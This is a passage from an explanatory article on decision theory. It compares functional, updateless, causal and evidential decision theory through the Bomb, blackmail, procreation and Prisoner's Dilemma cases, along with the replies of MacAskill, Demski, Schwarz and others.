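Taking Left is the better mapping if D is below about $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, taking Left costs 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average, and it would still be better if the predictor erred in anything less than about one in 100,000 cases. But a person who has seen the bomb is choosing between losing D and losing $100.

MacAskill appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and about what each act will yield should take the act that yields the most. Taking Left violates this principle. MacAskill adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would also rule out taking Left, in case a Bayesian objects that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill finds FDT's advice here much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT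 or EDT.

### Judging the choice by the odds beforehand

One reply is that taking Left is best across all the situations the person might have faced. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, measures success by expected utility under the prior of the decision problem. By that standard, CDT and EDT fail in Bomb. Demski also argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. The process MacAskill describes almost always leaves the Left box empty for people who would take it. On this view, someone who objects to the bomb is like a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and calls the bet irrational.

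The comparison works for the choice of a mapping but less well for the act, because the gambler has no decision left to make, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right.

MacAskill doubts that the prior is the right standard. Suppose you used to expect that you would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Avocado seems best according to your prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best mapping under the prior is "choose whichever you turn out to like", which leads to hummus. Here, as in Dai's urn example, following the best mapping gives the same result as updating on the evidence. They give different results in Bomb because the predictor's earlier move depends on what the person would do later.

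Guaranteed Payoffs also has a drawback, noted in comments under MacAskill's essay. It forbids paying in Parfit's hitchhiker and in a bet much like counterfactual mugging, although agents who would pay do better on average in both. A defender can accept this drawback, just as two-boxers accept leaving Newcomb's problem with less money.

### Does the tiny error rate matter?

Another reply is that people who take Left almost never face the situation described in the case, and never would if the predictor were perfect. This explains why the mapping does so little harm on average, but it doesn't help someone who is already looking at the bomb.

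The extreme numbers may also distort our judgement. Another comment under the essay points out that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the error rate. If the predictor errs 5% of the time, then on average taking Left costs 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 and taking Right costs 0.95 × $100 = $95. FDT still recommends Left, although one in every 20 people who follow this advice will see the fine and pay $1,000 to avoid a $100 fee. The two sides still disagree about this case, even though it is neither horrifying nor nearly impossible.

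### Could the person be the simulation?

The predictor ran a simulation, so the person looking at the boxes might be inside it. A comment under MacAskill's essay distinguishes two versions of the case. If the simulated person saw an empty left box, the simulation tested only whether they would take a harmless box, which anyone would. A person who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT recommends Right. If the simulated person saw a bomb, the real and simulated people have the same input, so neither can tell which they are. If the simulated one takes Left, the real one saves $100.

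In the second version, the argument for Left works only if the person cares about the copy. A selfish person could reason that if they are the simulation, the choice makes no difference to them because the simulation is about to end, and if they are real, Left will burn them. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks histories of the whole world without marking one person in them as "me".

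The chance of being the simulation also depends on what the person is disposed to do. The simulated person always sees a bomb. If the person is disposed to take Left, the real one almost never sees a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly simulated and can safely take Left. If the person is disposed to take Right, the real one nearly always sees a bomb too, so the chance of being simulated is only about half, and taking Left would carry about a 50% risk of burning. The argument therefore favors whichever disposition the person already has, and it can't show that Left is right unless the person is already comparing whole mappings. It also fails if the predictor can predict accurately without simulating anyone conscious.

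### Blackmail, procreation and a dog walker

Schwarz makes the same objection with less extreme cases. In Blackmail, Stormy threatens to ruin Donald by revealing an indiscretion unless he pays her. Suppose she wants only $1. She is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and Donald will never face a similar choice again. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since Donald is already being blackmailed, but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

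Whether FDT refuses depends on the size of the demand relative to the cost of exposure, and on how reliably Stormy avoids threatening people who would refuse. Suppose exposure would cost Donald $100,000. Let a be the probability that Stormy threatens someone who would pay $1, and b the probability that she threatens someone who would refuse. Paying costs $1 × a on average and refusing costs $100,000 × b, so FDT refuses only if b is less than a/100,000. If she demanded $50,000, it would refuse whenever b was less than a/2. A commenter on Schwarz's post makes this point, and Schwarz replies that a sufficiently reliable blackmailer is still possible.

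In Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he might not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60 and non-existence 0, and let q be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same function. Staying childless has an expected value of 100(1 − q), so FDT recommends having children if q is above 0.4. Someone in his position who follows CDT stays childless and gets 100.

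Commenters object that this comparison is uneven. If the CDT follower's father had also followed CDT and faced the same choice, he would have stayed childless, and the son wouldn't exist. Whether FDT does better overall then depends on whether the average includes people who never exist. Also, the family's first ancestor to face the choice couldn't have had the same reason for having children. Schwarz replies that the man needs only some evidence that his father's choice was the same.

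A further case, which a commenter proposed and Schwarz reconstructed, is harder to dismiss. Alice works out that if she paid Fred $20 for walking her dog and later asked for $9 back, FDT would advise him to return it. This amuses her, so on Monday she pays him $20 instead of $10, and on Friday she asks for the $9. If Fred follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, and returns the $9. But Alice looked only at what FDT recommends, without checking whether Fred follows it. If he follows CDT, he also receives $20 and keeps it all, so every dog walker benefits from FDT's advice, but only those who follow it give back $9.

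### Acts, dispositions and plans

Philosophers were debating this question long before FDT. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and an earlier proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier compared "straightforward maximisers", who always choose the act with the best consequences for themselves, with "constrained maximisers". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even though they would do better by defecting, and defect against everyone else.

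Gauthier assumed that people can partly see each other's dispositions. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the averages are:

- constrained maximisers: 1 + 2pr − q(1 − r)
- straightforward maximisers: 1 + 4qr

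Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers if p/q is above (1 + 3r)/(2r), where p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other when they meet, q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one when they meet, and r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population. If they make up half the population, p must be more than 2.5 times q.

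Gauthier concluded that it's rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that acts which express a rational disposition are rational. Parfit accepted that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denied that this makes the resulting acts rational. In one of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats no longer work on him. It's rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally under its influence. By the same reasoning, it might be rational to become someone who takes Left in Bomb, but irrational to take Left.

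In Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice", an agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it is the plan, without needing a drug or special character to do so. A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it would then be willing to carry out. A sophisticated hitchhiker foresees that he won't pay the driver and has to stay in the desert, while a resolute one gets home and pays. UDT goes further by having the agent follow the plan it would have made, even if it never made one.

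In one case Schwarz describes, an agent is sure they will follow a plan that maximises expected utility, but they shouldn't follow it. Judging acts one at a time also has problems. Schwarz discusses two 2021 papers, one by Oesterheld and Conitzer and one by Gallow, which suggest that CDT gives bad advice in some sequences of choices.

### Right choices and good procedures

MacAskill distinguishes the standard for a right choice from the procedure an agent should use to choose. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but players rely on advice such as "don't bring the queen out too early". CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure would earn an agent the most, so FDT doesn't directly compete with the other two. He adds that the best procedure for a person is probably none of these theories, since nobody could do the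 calculations all the time and rules of thumb work better.

MacAskill's alternative, global CDT, applies CDT to everything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. Defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Being that sort of person has good effects if the game repeats or if other people can judge character. But becoming a different sort of person today can't affect a prediction made yesterday. So for someone who first hears of Bomb after the predictor has died, global CDT recommends neither taking Left nor becoming a person who would.

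Demski replies that we can evaluate an algorithm's output for a given input, among other things. Even CDT favours "Left" as the output for Bomb if a predictor has yet to examine the algorithm. Demski thinks that the best procedure should lead to the best policies, and these to the best acts, and that any theory on which they don't is flawed. CDT and EDT agents would often choose to follow FDT in later problems, whereas Demski says that an FDT agent would choose to keep following FDT. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* disputes this for FDT as published, which updates on observations. An agent following that version would switch to UDT before some simple games. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer may avoid this problem.

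### A theory of commitment

A proposal from July 2026 is to stop treating UDT and FDT as theories of rational choice and call them "commitment theory". Both sides already agree that binding yourself in advance can be beneficial, for instance to refuse blackmail. Under the proposal, you should make one general commitment as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer, pays the driver and takes Left, but can still agree with critics that taking Left is not a rational act in the ordinary sense.

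This explains how the two sides can agree about the facts and still give opposite advice. But UDT recommends Left even to someone who never made the commitment, and this explanation gives that person no reason to take it. A commenter on MacAskill's essay similarly argues that even a selfish person would bind themselves to taking Left before opening their eyes, but that if they didn't, it may be rational for them to take Right once they see the bomb.

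The proposal also works only if people can bind themselves by deciding to. Telling yourself at night to get up early sometimes works, but keeping a commitment to burn to death would be much harder. As with global CDT, the change comes too late to affect earlier predictions. The proposal includes the reply that nobody has yet predicted people in enough detail for this to matter, which may be true of humans but not of programs whose code others have read. The proposal also doesn't specify how other agents' outputs depend on one's own, so it still needs an account of logical counterfactuals.

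### More utility than whom?

*Cheating Death in Damascus* defends FDT partly by arguing that its followers outperform CDT and EDT agents when predictors are accurate. Schwarz points out that this depends on which agents we compare. Among people who see a full box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, CDT followers do better because they take an extra $1,000. They also do better among people who have already received a blackmail threat. If we instead compare everyone who enters the experiment, FDT followers do better because more of them see a full box and fewer receive threats.

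Schwarz agrees that the second comparison is reasonable for an engineer who wants to build an agent that earns as much as possible over its lifetime. But Schwarz prefers to test theories across many decision problems, regardless of how agents came to face them, and concedes that this test can't be proven better. Restricting the comparison to fair problems doesn't resolve the dispute, because the two sides also disagree about what an outcome depends on.

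The engineer could also build a CDT agent with different goals. Two copies might each value the other's payoff as much as their own. Cooperating would then give a total of 6 if the other copy cooperates and 5 if it defects, while defecting would give 5 and 2, so CDT recommends cooperating. But such an agent also cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0 for itself, which an FDT agent would avoid by defecting.

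Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow. MacAskill answers that you might want her to follow FDT if you didn't know what was in the boxes, and CDT if you did.

### Letting the theories compete

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated 10,000 agents playing one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in random pairs, with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. A third always defected (as CDT recommends), a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Before each game, the agents received a signal of their opponent's type that was correct 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal indicated another FDT agent and otherwise defected.

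In the first generation, the FDT agents had an average payoff of 6.8, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to reproduce, and FDT agents took over the population. When the signal was correct only 60% of the time, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65% accuracy. FDT agents also took over when they started as roughly 10% of the population, but only if random mutations occasionally changed an agent's type. Without mutations, the proportions stayed about the same.

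This supports Gauthier's claim that conditional cooperation can be advantageous when people can partly read each other. It is weaker evidence for FDT, since any agent with the same signal and response rule would do equally well. The model also leaves out EDT and defectors that look like FDT agents. In a population of only FDT agents, each averages 6.7, but the first defector that looked like them would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4.

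Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines a decision theory's performance as the average utility that would result if a policymaker made a whole population follow it. If agents' beliefs are accurate and a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as EDT. In Newcomb's problem, the theory may also affect the prediction. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Switching everyone to CDT gains x and loses zΔ on average, so CDT does better if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 for prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000.

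If the predictor looks only at things like age and sex, which don't depend on the theory, Δ is 0 and CDT wins. If it looks at eye movements or brain activity, which the theory might affect, even a slight influence can be enough for EDT to win. Sjölander doesn't test FDT, but if the prediction responds to FDT's output by the same amount, an FDT agent with an accurate graph would also compare x with zΔ and match whichever of the two theories did better. By this measure, people should also take Left in Bomb. The policymaker changes the theory before the predictor examines anyone, so the measure counts effects on the prediction, as FDT does. A critic who thinks that only the effects of the present act matter will therefore reject both the measure and FDT.
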